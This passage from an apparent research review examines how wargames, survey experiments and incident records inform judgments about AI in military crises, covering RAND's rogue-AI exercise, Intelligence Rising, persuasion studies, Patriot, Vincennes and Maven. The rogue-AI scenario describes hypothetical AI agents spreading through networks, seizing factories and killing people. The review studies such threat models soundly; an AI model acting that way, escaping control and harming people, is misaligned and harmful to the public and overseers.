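The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and require an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it in the same week, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first turn could rule out the right response in the second.

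Players in all four sessions suggested investing in faster attribution (establishing who or what caused an attack). They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This resembles the third round of the CSIS game, in which players who knew less about their rival's AI struck harder, though here the players only predicted their own behaviour.

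Attribution dominated the discussion partly because of the scenario's design. The scenario withheld the attacker's identity, and the players first had to decide how to respond to that uncertainty. Almost any group would have concluded that it needed to know who was responsible. It is more informative that the players considered the responses to different suspects incompatible, since they might instead have found one plan that suited every suspect.

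In free discussion, players also raised problems that a menu of options could have hidden. One group realized that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to coordinate with companies and allies. Two groups discussed how the public might react but could not agree on what to tell people. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Researchers could use these points to write better vignettes or add options to a wargame.

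Most of the players were less senior than the people they played. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One session had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official among 12 players. Smith and colleagues mostly report what "participants" thought without separating officials from analysts, so some of the views they describe may be mainly those of analysts.

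### Repeated races to advanced AI

Repeating a game shows whether an outcome depends on one unusual group of players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. The game grew out of a looser role-play, whose makers said in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) that such games could educate players as well as explore plausible futures.

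Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams playing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses two policy actions and decides what AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The teams are racing towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

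Cyber-espionage was common from the early turns. Military force seldom played a major role before the end, and when it did, the dispute was usually over Taiwan. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island to seize its chip factories. The facilitators also found that building up cyber capabilities was more destabilizing than building up military forces, perhaps because teams could keep a cyber buildup secret.

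The greatest danger came at the end of the games, when in "quite a few" of them the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from completing its AI. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the side falling behind feared permanent domination because no treaty guaranteed its independence. This resembles the problem Fearon described, in which a stronger rival could later break a settlement.

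Agreements did little to prevent this. Few games produced an agreement to slow or share AI development, and when one did, at least one party with substantial research capacity usually broke it. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks of AI.

These patterns are unlikely to come from one reckless group, but the game's rules may have produced them. Accumulating military or cyber power can help a team meet the victory conditions. After an agreement, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect, which reminds everyone that cheating is possible. The designers also made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early. And a team that attacks in the last turn doesn't have to play through the consequences.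 Running more games under the same rules can't show how much each of these features matters. Instructions did matter in League and Dawson's study, where language models turned to nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

The records are also incomplete. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter. The three facilitators who supplied the findings also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. Each listed the patterns he remembered, using the forms as a prompt. They then grouped their lists in a session led by a fourth author, who had not run the games. This is a sensible way to collect impressions, but it can't show how many cases a phrase like "quite a few" covers.

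Intelligence Rising also lacked senior players. Its participants included groups from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, university courses and student societies. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The games are therefore better evidence of how people interested in AI imagine presidents behaving than of how presidents behave.

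### Designers and sponsors

A report can also present the designers' own ideas as findings. In 1995 RAND ran a Day After exercise about cyberattacks during a conflict between Iran and the United States and its allies, repeating it six times in all and revising it along the way. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) explain in *Strategic Information Warfare* that the designers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the systems and rules that would keep the country running during an attack. The players liked it, and the report lists a study of its feasibility among the recommendations presented as emerging from the exercises. The players' approval is useful information, but someone who read only the recommendations might think the players had come up with the idea.

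The options presented to players may also explain a contrast between the two cyberattack exercises. In 1995 the players broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not be an effective defence. Thirty years later, every group in the rogue-AI exercise wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected. But the later scenario described a government already considering a shutdown of digital systems, and it involved robots that were killing people, so the contrast does not by itself show that AI makes people favour more drastic measures.

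In the 1995 sessions, players' views of the threat almost always shifted in the same direction, apparently towards seeing it as more serious. They may have learned something, or hours of discussing an alarming story may have alarmed them. RAND could have tested this by giving some groups a scenario in which the country's defences held.

Sponsors can influence which questions an exercise asks and which lessons its report emphasizes. The US Air Force paid for the 1993 nuclear study, which concluded that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions implied by the players' concerns. A report written for the Navy from the same notes might have given more attention to submarines. Donors to RAND's work on the rogue-AI scenario included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who both fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. But Smith and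 colleagues acknowledge deliberately emphasizing loss of control over AI, and a project with other priorities might have spent the two hours on a different problem.

In Europe, the UK AI Security Institute helped develop an exercise in which governments had no independent way to evaluate AI, and the officials taking part then asked for one. The scenario gave them a strong reason to ask, though the request may still be sensible.

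### What an official could infer

An American official deciding whether to fund a team that traces cyberattacks can infer from the rogue-AI report that a slow investigation could force the president to choose between incompatible responses without knowing which one fits. A single well-informed group would be enough to show that this problem can arise, and players in all four sessions discussed it. The official can also check the players' reasoning, because it depends on what each response would involve, not on how many players preferred it. But she can't tell how much decisions would improve with faster attribution, because no group had it.

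Players in every session called for cooperation with China in the second turn, but this doesn't show that learning of an AI's involvement makes officials more willing to cooperate. The report doesn't give the number of players who favoured cooperation, but suppose that 4 of 13 did so in the first turn and 11 in the second. Between the turns, players learned that an AI had carried out the attack, but also that China had not, that the attackers were spreading worldwide, and that they were taking control of factories. Any of these facts could have changed the seven players' minds.

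Organizers could isolate the effect of AI by telling a second set of groups that criminals had lost control of ordinary malicious software, which was spreading just as fast and doing the same damage. If support for cooperation in those groups rose from 4 players to 10, six of the seven changes would probably have happened without AI.

RAND can hold enough sessions for such an experiment. If it had used one scenario for its first 52 sessions and randomly assigned each group one of two versions of the second turn, it could have compared two sets of 26 groups, with about the same margin of error as the Stanford wargame. Smith and colleagues instead propose giving future groups new tools, such as rapid attribution. They could measure the tools' effects by assigning them to groups at random and keeping the rest of the scenario fixed, which they did not do in their first four sessions.

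## How far the results carry to real decision-makers

Whether a result carries over depends on the decision-maker and the decision it is applied to. The aircraft task may be a good guide to how a lieutenant in a targeting cell will treat a computer's label, but a poor guide to how a prime minister will treat a computer's forecast of a rival's next move. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly 2021) reviews how researchers can evaluate and report such claims. In a common framework, researchers ask whether the result would hold for other people, a different version of the treatment, another outcome and another setting. A study can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, West Point's cadets will become officers, but the adviser they dealt with was a one-line message.

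How much of a result has to carry over also depends on its use. An army deciding how many hours of training to pay for needs to know the size of an effect, which may change with the people, the system or the pressure they are under. Someone developing a theory of war may need to know only the effect's direction. If experts find a fatal accident caused by a machine more deserving of retaliation than one caused by a person, ministers may well agree, even if the effect is half as large for them.

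### Officials and the public

Many experiments on AI and force use the general public because officials are hard to reach. The best-known defence of this practice is *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, a 2022 article by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. He collected 26 studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary citizens and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and drew 162 comparisons from them. The difference between the treatment's effects on elites and on citizens was statistically significant in 39 comparisons (24 percent). After a correction for the number of tests, it remained significant in 19 (12 percent).

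Kertzer compared effects, which can be the same in two groups whose opinions differ. Suppose automating a nuclear threat lowers support for an attack from 60 to 50 percent among ministers and from 40 to 30 percent among the public. The ministers are more willing to attack with or without automation, but the effect is 10 percentage points in each group, so Kertzer would count this as no gap.

He also compared opinions directly, using surveys of American foreign-policy leaders and the American public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the apparent influence of high office may therefore come from differences in age, education and income.

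Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's main result survived many checks, but they doubted how informative it was. If nobody pays attention to the detail that researchers vary, its effect will be about zero among both elites and citizens, who will then seem to agree. They dropped 23 comparisons that were placebos, were not political or only checked whether participants had noticed the treatment, then pooled similar ones, which left 90. The share with a significant gap between elites and the public, after correction, rose to 23 percent. Only 28 treatments had a clear effect on the public, and elites reacted differently to 12 of those. Of the 30 with a clear effect on elites, the public reacted differently to 19.

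The 63 percent figure probably exaggerates the gap. Elite samples are often small, and an effect in a small sample is more likely to be significant if chance has inflated it. Selecting significant effects therefore favours cases in which elites happened to look unusual. The objection is still a good one, because Kertzer's numbers are better grounds for using the public to look for an effect than for assuming that officials would show the same one.

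Guntermann and Lenz also separated treatments that test well-established psychological biases, which they expected elites and citizens to share. Subtracting from their totals shows a gap before correction in 5 of those 24 comparisons, compared with 27 of the other 66. So if automation bias is a general human weakness, civilians may be a fair guide to how officers will behave in an identification task. They are probably a worse guide to scenarios about a rival's AI, where answers may depend on knowledge of weapons, alliances and the rival.

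A direct test would put the same crisis to decision-makers and the public. Anton Peez did this for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in a paired experiment that included 253 US executive staffers and covered both their opinions and their decisions. Few studies on AI do the same. Schwartz and Horowitz gave their Estonian scenario to citizens and MPs. The two groups reacted differently, but the method also changed, because every MP saw both versions.

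### Cadets, mid-career officers and ministers

The word "elite" covers people with very different jobs. A cadet has passed a demanding selection and had some training but has never commanded troops in war. A mid-career officer has probably worked with sensors that failed and subordinates who were wrong. A minister may have no military background and reads a short summary that other people wrote.

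Kahn and colleagues reasonably present their cadets as likely future leaders, but a 22-year-old cadet needs more than two decades to become a general, and by then both the officer and the AI systems will have changed. The researchers acknowledge that mid- and late-career officers might be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets because of differences in age, experience and training.

Experience probably changes judgment. Someone who has seen many false alarms may recognize the next one, and someone who has signed orders knows what it is like to answer for them. People who reach high office are also not typical of those who started out, so ministers could differ from cadets even if the job taught them nothing.

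But experience improves judgment mainly when people find out whether they were right. In training, an air-defence officer can check hundreds of radar tracks against the correct answer. Almost no minister has made several decisions in a nuclear crisis, and a minister who avoids war never learns whether a firmer or softer line would also have worked. Experience should therefore protect officers from a machine's mistakes about aircraft better than it protects ministers from a machine's bad strategic advice. A long career could even do harm by making people confident about a kind of decision they have never practised.

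The existing studies are consistent with the view that experience matters, but they do not prove it. Cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians, and war college students set stricter conditions for trusting AI than younger cadets did. Neither study could assign experience at random, and no experiment has given cadets, colonels and ministers the same task.

### Countries missing from the elite samples

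Civilians from China, Russia and Brazil have answered surveys about AI weapons or advice, but the officers and officials in the main studies came overwhelmingly from the United States, its NATO allies and Israel. None of these studies reports sampling officials or officers from China, Russia, India or Pakistan, although many of the crises that most worry researchers would involve those countries' governments.

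Statistical adjustment can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. Suppose a treatment raises support for a strike by 10 points among junior officers and 2 points among senior ones. A sample that is 80 percent junior gives an average effect of 8.4 points. If the decision-makers are 80 percent senior, researchers can give the senior respondents more weight, which lowers the estimate to 3.6 points. This works because the sample includes some senior officers. If it had none, there would be no senior responses to weight. For the same reason, weighting can't make a sample with no Chinese colonels represent them.

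The missing officers might treat AI differently from American officers. An officer who expects punishment for overruling an approved system may follow it more readily than an American would, while one who expects punishment for any mistake may refuse to act on it without a superior's signature. These two guesses lead to opposite predictions about escalation. Nobody has collected the evidence an American planner would need to assume that the other side's officers treat AI as his own do.

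### From one line of advice to a conversation

In most of these experiments, participants read a label or a short description of an AI and have no way to question it.

Several of the studies also date from 2022 and 2023, which is old for research on AI. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings lose value over time when their subject changes quickly, a problem he calls temporal validity and treats as a form of external validity. He was writing about the internet, but the argument applies well here. A respondent in 2022 may have pictured an "AI algorithm" as a program that sorts photographs, while one in 2026 may picture a chatbot they used that morning. An experiment repeated with the same wording could therefore be testing a different treatment.

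The most relevant evidence about newer systems comes from research on political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it with a person or an AI assigned to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

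The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

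When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

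In a crisis, this could make automation bias worse. If a staff officer needs two minutes to check each claim, 12 claims would take 24 minutes, but 37 would take 74, longer than the hour the president's advisers have in the blockade scenario. An officer who catches a one-line mistake by looking at an aircraft's tail may miss the same mistake when it comes with three dozen plausible reasons.

A more persuasive aid could also reduce algorithm aversion, and the two changes may happen together. Suppose an officer and an aid disagree in 100 cases, and the aid is right in 73. If a one-line message persuades the officer 30 percent of the time, whether or not the aid is right, he corrects about 22 mistakes and makes about 8 new ones. If a fuller argument persuades him 60 percent of the time, he corrects about 44 and makes about 16 new ones. He is right more often overall but makes twice as many errors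 of commission. If the aid were right in only half of the disagreements, the extra persuasion would not make him right more often. The aid's accuracy matters more when its arguments are more persuasive, and the user may not know how accurate it is.

Conversation with a chatbot might also reduce automation bias, since an officer can ask for the source or for the best case against the recommendation. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, designs that encourage people to question and verify a system's output are the most effective at reducing this bias. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Whether a chatbot helps may depend on whether the officer uses it to test a conclusion or to get one.

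These findings have not been tested in crises. Hackenburg and colleagues studied online volunteers and domestic policy, and they instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a military decision aid might be instructed to inform. Participants did not know whether their partner was a machine, so the study did not test whether people defer to an adviser because it is an AI. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and officials would usually know a good deal. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, whereas a president may listen more to an adviser of twenty years' standing than to a debating champion or a machine.

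### Ticking an answer, rating trust and ordering a strike

These studies measure different acts. A participant who labels a picture "enemy" on a screen makes a factual claim that a researcher can check, then moves on to the next picture. A trust rating doesn't commit the participant to anything. An order to strike reflects a judgment about the risks, the law and the alternatives as well as a belief about the facts, and the person who gives it may not be able to take it back.

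A treatment can affect one of these without affecting another. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier work, AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated. Information-heavy conversations were good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to act politically. Their fourth experiment asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so they told the AI to concentrate on what a donation achieves. The AI raised giving by about 21 pence over the comparison group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can change behaviour as well as opinion, though the behaviour here cost participants less than a pound.

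Effects also wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters for public support for a weapons programme, which depends on lasting changes of opinion, but not for an order that a commander must give within the hour, which a short-lived effect can still influence.

The size of an effect is especially hard to carry over from a survey to real crises when the outcome is much more common in one than in the other. Suppose a vignette about a rival's AI raises support for a strike from 40 to 50 percent. Real governments order such strikes in far fewer than 40 percent of crises. If the true chance in some incident is 2 percent, adding 10 points would raise it to 12 percent, which is implausible. Another option is to apply the change in odds, which rose by half in the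 survey, from 2:3 to 1:1. The same increase would raise the chance in the real incident from 2 to about 3 percent, but nobody knows whether odds carry over any better than percentages do.

### Stakes, fatigue and staff

Survey respondents face no real consequences if they order a disastrous strike. Lushenko points out that political leaders could lose office, and commanders their posts, if a war based on a machine's advice failed. The prospect of blame might make officials check the advice more carefully, but it might also make them more inclined to follow it, because they could defend themselves by saying they had followed an approved system. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If officials expect to be judged this way, they may be slower than survey respondents to act on a machine's warning.

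The effect of fatigue is just as hard to predict. Checking takes effort, so a commander on his third night without sleep might accept whatever the screen displays, which would increase automation bias. But changing his mind also takes effort, so he might instead cling to his first impression, which would increase algorithm aversion. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same identification task at the start and end of a long exercise.

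Experiments also tend to show the AI's output directly to the decision-maker, while a minister may never see it. An analyst reads it, a colonel turns it into a recommendation and a general presents it. By then it may look like human advice. Suppose the analyst passes on 20 percent of a system's false warnings and the general catches half of those, so 10 percent of the false warnings reach the minister. If the general relaxes because an analyst has already approved the warning, and catches only a quarter, 15 percent get through. Whyte's 2023 experiments, in which people acted on less information when they perceived a human in the loop, give some reason to worry that the general would relax in this way. An experiment that tests one person using the AI alone can't measure this effect, though it can measure the analyst's mistakes.

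Kahn and colleagues observe that an army could also instruct personnel, through its standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeyed would make the same mistake as someone with automation bias, but because of the procedure, so training individuals to be sceptical would do little good. The researchers suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. One could require half of the teams to explain in writing any decision to override the AI, then compare how many bad recommendations each group accepts.

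### Whether groups correct mistakes

Leaders usually decide with advisers around them, which can protect against one person's bias. If each of five advisers has a 30 percent chance of believing a false warning and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will believe it only about 16 percent of the time. But if all five read the same screen and find the same explanation convincing, the group will be wrong about as often as any one of them. When each has a 60 percent chance of believing the false warning, a vote makes things worse, because the majority will be wrong about 68 percent of the time even if they judge independently.

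*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, reported three large group experiments on other biases that can push people towards conflict. These included reading hostile intent into others' actions and discounting a proposal because it came from a rival. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and more diverse groups were no less biased.

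These experiments did not involve AI, but the first bias resembles the mistake officials might make in taking a machine's accident for an attack. If that mistake follows the same pattern, studies of individuals will be a better guide to cabinets than critics suppose. Automation bias could follow a different pattern. One person who knows how a treaty or a radar actually works can correct the whole group, as the Latvian attaché did at George Mason. Social pressure can also spread reliance on AI. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and that this effect is likely to be strong in the armed forces, where subordinates follow the norms their leaders set.

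Wargames are the natural way to study how decision-makers judge crises involving AI. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider stress their ecological validity, meaning that conditions in the game resemble those in which people really make such decisions. Players have roles, limited time, colleagues who disagree and an opponent who may punish their mistakes.

Critics reply that a game can resemble a real crisis and still give inaccurate results. Players know that nobody will die, so they may take a gamble they would refuse in office, or act boldly to impress the colleagues watching. Designers choose which facts are available, and a vivid scenario can make a far-fetched danger seem likely. A game can also be realistic in ways that don't matter to the question, with detailed maps and uniforms but an AI that players aren't allowed to question. Games are good at showing how a group reaches a decision,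 but these problems are reasons to be wary of treating the share of teams that went to war as a forecast. Randomly assigning the AI condition deals with some of the criticism, since bravado should affect both sides of the comparison, but it doesn't help if bravado changes how players treat the AI.

### What a small game can detect

Realism also reduces statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. If about half of participants choose an outcome, such as recommending a strike, and each of two conditions has 100 people, chance alone makes the difference between the two percentages vary with a standard error of about 7 points. An observed difference must be about twice that, or 14 points, to be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. For 80 percent of studies to reach significance, the true difference must be about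 6 points larger still, or 20 points.

In a wargame with 24 teams in each of two conditions, the standard error of the difference between conditions is about 14 points, so the observed difference must reach 28 points to be statistically significant. To have a good chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference has to be about 40 points, such as a rise in support for a strike from 30 to 70 percent. With five officers per team, the game would need 240 officers.

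| People or teams per condition | True difference it can detect with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40 points | 18% |
| 50 | 28 points | 32% |
| 100 | 20 points | 56% |
| 400 | 10 points | 99% |

A null result from a small game is weak evidence that AI has no effect. A researcher might start out thinking that AI is equally likely to change the strike rate by 15 points or not at all. She runs a game with 24 teams per condition and finds no significant difference. That would happen 95 percent of the time if AI had no effect and 82 percent of the time if it had the 15-point effect, so her confidence that there is no effect should rise only from 50 to 54 percent. The same null result with 400 people per condition should raise it to about 99 percent.

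Significant results from small games mislead in a different way, by overstating the effect. With 24 teams per condition, a difference must be at least 28 points to be significant. If the true difference is 15 points, every significant result in the right direction will be nearly double that or more. Policymakers will therefore think AI matters more than it does if they hear only about the significant results, and that it doesn't matter if they hear only about the null ones.

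Low statistical power is also common outside wargames. Guntermann and Lenz cite a 2022 meta-analysis that put average power in political science at 11 percent. At that level, a study would miss the effect it was looking for about nine times in ten. Reports on small AI wargames should at least give the range of effects that the data allow. If the difference was 5 points but could be anything from 23 points less to 33 points more, it is wrong to conclude that AI made no difference.

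### Why researchers experiment anyway

Despite these weaknesses, the alternatives to experiments are worse in other ways. Serious crises between major powers are rare, and governments may keep the records secret for decades. States also don't adopt AI at random. Suppose historians eventually compared 20 crises and found that governments using AI decision aids had fought in four out of ten, and those without in two out of ten. The governments with AI might have bought it because they expected a war, or because they were richer and better armed. Researchers can't randomly assign AI systems to governments to find out whether the AI itself made war more likely.

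Evidence from past crises also has an external-validity problem. The people, stakes and exhaustion were real in October 1962, but no one in the White House was consulting a machine that could dispute their reasoning. Historical cases resemble a crisis involving AI most closely in their people and setting, but they lack the treatment, which is the AI itself. Experiments can at least give participants some version of the AI and vary only that.

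Experiments are also well suited to testing broad reassurances. If a defence ministry claims that a human in the loop will catch an AI's mistakes, researchers need only show that trained people often miss mistakes they had the means to catch. The ministry could fairly reply that real operators would be more careful, but it should then have to provide some evidence. A result that shows no harm is harder to apply to real operations, because cadets who resist bad advice in a quiet classroom may not resist it under fire.

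A better design would repeat the same basic comparison with both cadets and colonels, with both a one-line aid and a conversational one, and with both a survey answer and a team's written order as the outcome. The size of the effect would surely differ across versions. But if five independent versions all showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen by chance only one time in sixteen, it would be easier to believe that the effect has the same direction in a group nobody had studied. Researchers would have to register all five versions beforehand, because the argument fails if they publish only the ones that worked.

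Armed forces could run more realistic experiments with little extra effort. They already hold staff exercises that last for days, in which officers and staff from real headquarters work while short of sleep, though they face no real enemy. They could randomly give some teams a decision aid that makes a few checkable mistakes, give others the same advice from a human cell, and record which mistakes each team catches.

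## Records of real incidents and deployed systems

Armed forces have investigated several incidents in which people using automated systems attacked the wrong target. These people faced real danger and consequences, so the records can show whether the errors seen in experiments also happen in war. The best-documented cases involve two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both are older than modern AI, but their crews also had to decide when to trust a machine's output.

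### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot missile system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both airmen, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first incident. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The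 crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

This was an error of commission, but neither investigation blamed the crew. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry agreed that the IFF had a fault, which the cockpit may not have displayed, but it also found problems with Patriot's design, procedures and training. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery had gone into action before its communications equipment arrived from the United States, so the crew knew little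 about other aircraft nearby. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. In training, the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, but had not practised spotting false alarms.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how several people made the same mistake in the second incident. One battery took the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the others involved more confident but added little independent evidence, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

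### Why Patriot's crews trusted it

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory examines how Patriot units came to make these mistakes. He reports that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying targets, but software upgrades did not fully fix this and operators' training did not cover it. Apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged trust in the system, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

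Requiring a person to approve each launch did not prevent every mistaken attack. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that in some of the incidents the Patriot system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

Trusting Patriot was riskier in this war because enemy missiles were rare, and in those conditions even a system that almost never misjudges an aircraft can be wrong in a large share of its warnings. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If each flight had given Patriot one chance to mistake an aircraft for a missile, two mistakes would mean that it handled 99.995 percent of them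 correctly. But by Hawley's count, US crews engaged only 11 targets, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of their engagements.

Whether the crews showed automation bias depends on which warnings one counts. Nine of all eleven were right, and with that record a crew with a minute to decide and their own lives at stake could reasonably fire. However, all nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. The only supposed anti-radiation missile that US crews engaged was the Tornado, so Patriot's success against ballistic missiles was a poor reason to trust it when it reported an anti-radiation missile.

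### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, and flew towards the ship. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The table draws on his review and on two Los Angeles Times accounts of the main report, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* and *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

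| | What the crew believed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending, possibly to attack | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Speed | That of a fighter jet | 400 to 475 miles per hour |
| IFF signal | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | The airliner was not sending that code |
| Position | Three or four miles off the centre of the air corridor, which the captain thought unusual for an airliner | Inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide |

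The clearest individual error was a sailor's report that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

The equipment made mistakes easier to make. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The operator who checked the IFF signal had to follow the aircraft by manually moving the area he was querying. He may have left it over Bandar Abbas and picked up another aircraft's signal. Crowe also wanted a senior officer to confirm or correct important reports, especially those that arrived just before the captain might fire.

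Crowe still doubted that these errors changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the captain would have treated it the same way. But Crowe was judging his own service, and his first public account had wrongly described the airliner as diving and outside its usual corridor.

The case is also a weaker example of algorithm aversion than it may seem. Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point study that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. According to Crowe, Aegis collected accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. If he is right, there was no recommendation to reject. The crew misread good data under stress, which does not require distrust of the system. They may even have trusted one instrument too much, if the IFF signal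 came from another aircraft.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organizations can build a bias into their procedures. The two systems have similar automatic functions, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while on an Aegis ship several sailors help identify each aircraft. The argument is persuasive for the Army because its guidance came before the Patriot accidents. For the Navy, the study quotes a 1991 training manual, which warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may malfunction. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned, and the Navy may have become more cautious because of the incident.

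### Maven and the school in Minab

The nearest recent parallel involves the Maven Smart System, the AI decision aid that US Central Command used in the war against Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes the Pentagon's internal investigation based on accounts from unnamed officials who took part in the investigation.

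By their account, the site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it that way. Satellite images showed that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes to the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the database. Planners entered the outdated listing into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

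The officials said some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If so, they took the lack of an alert to mean the entry was sound, which would be an error of omission like those Skitka's students made. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because the personnel may have relied on Maven for a check it was never meant to perform.

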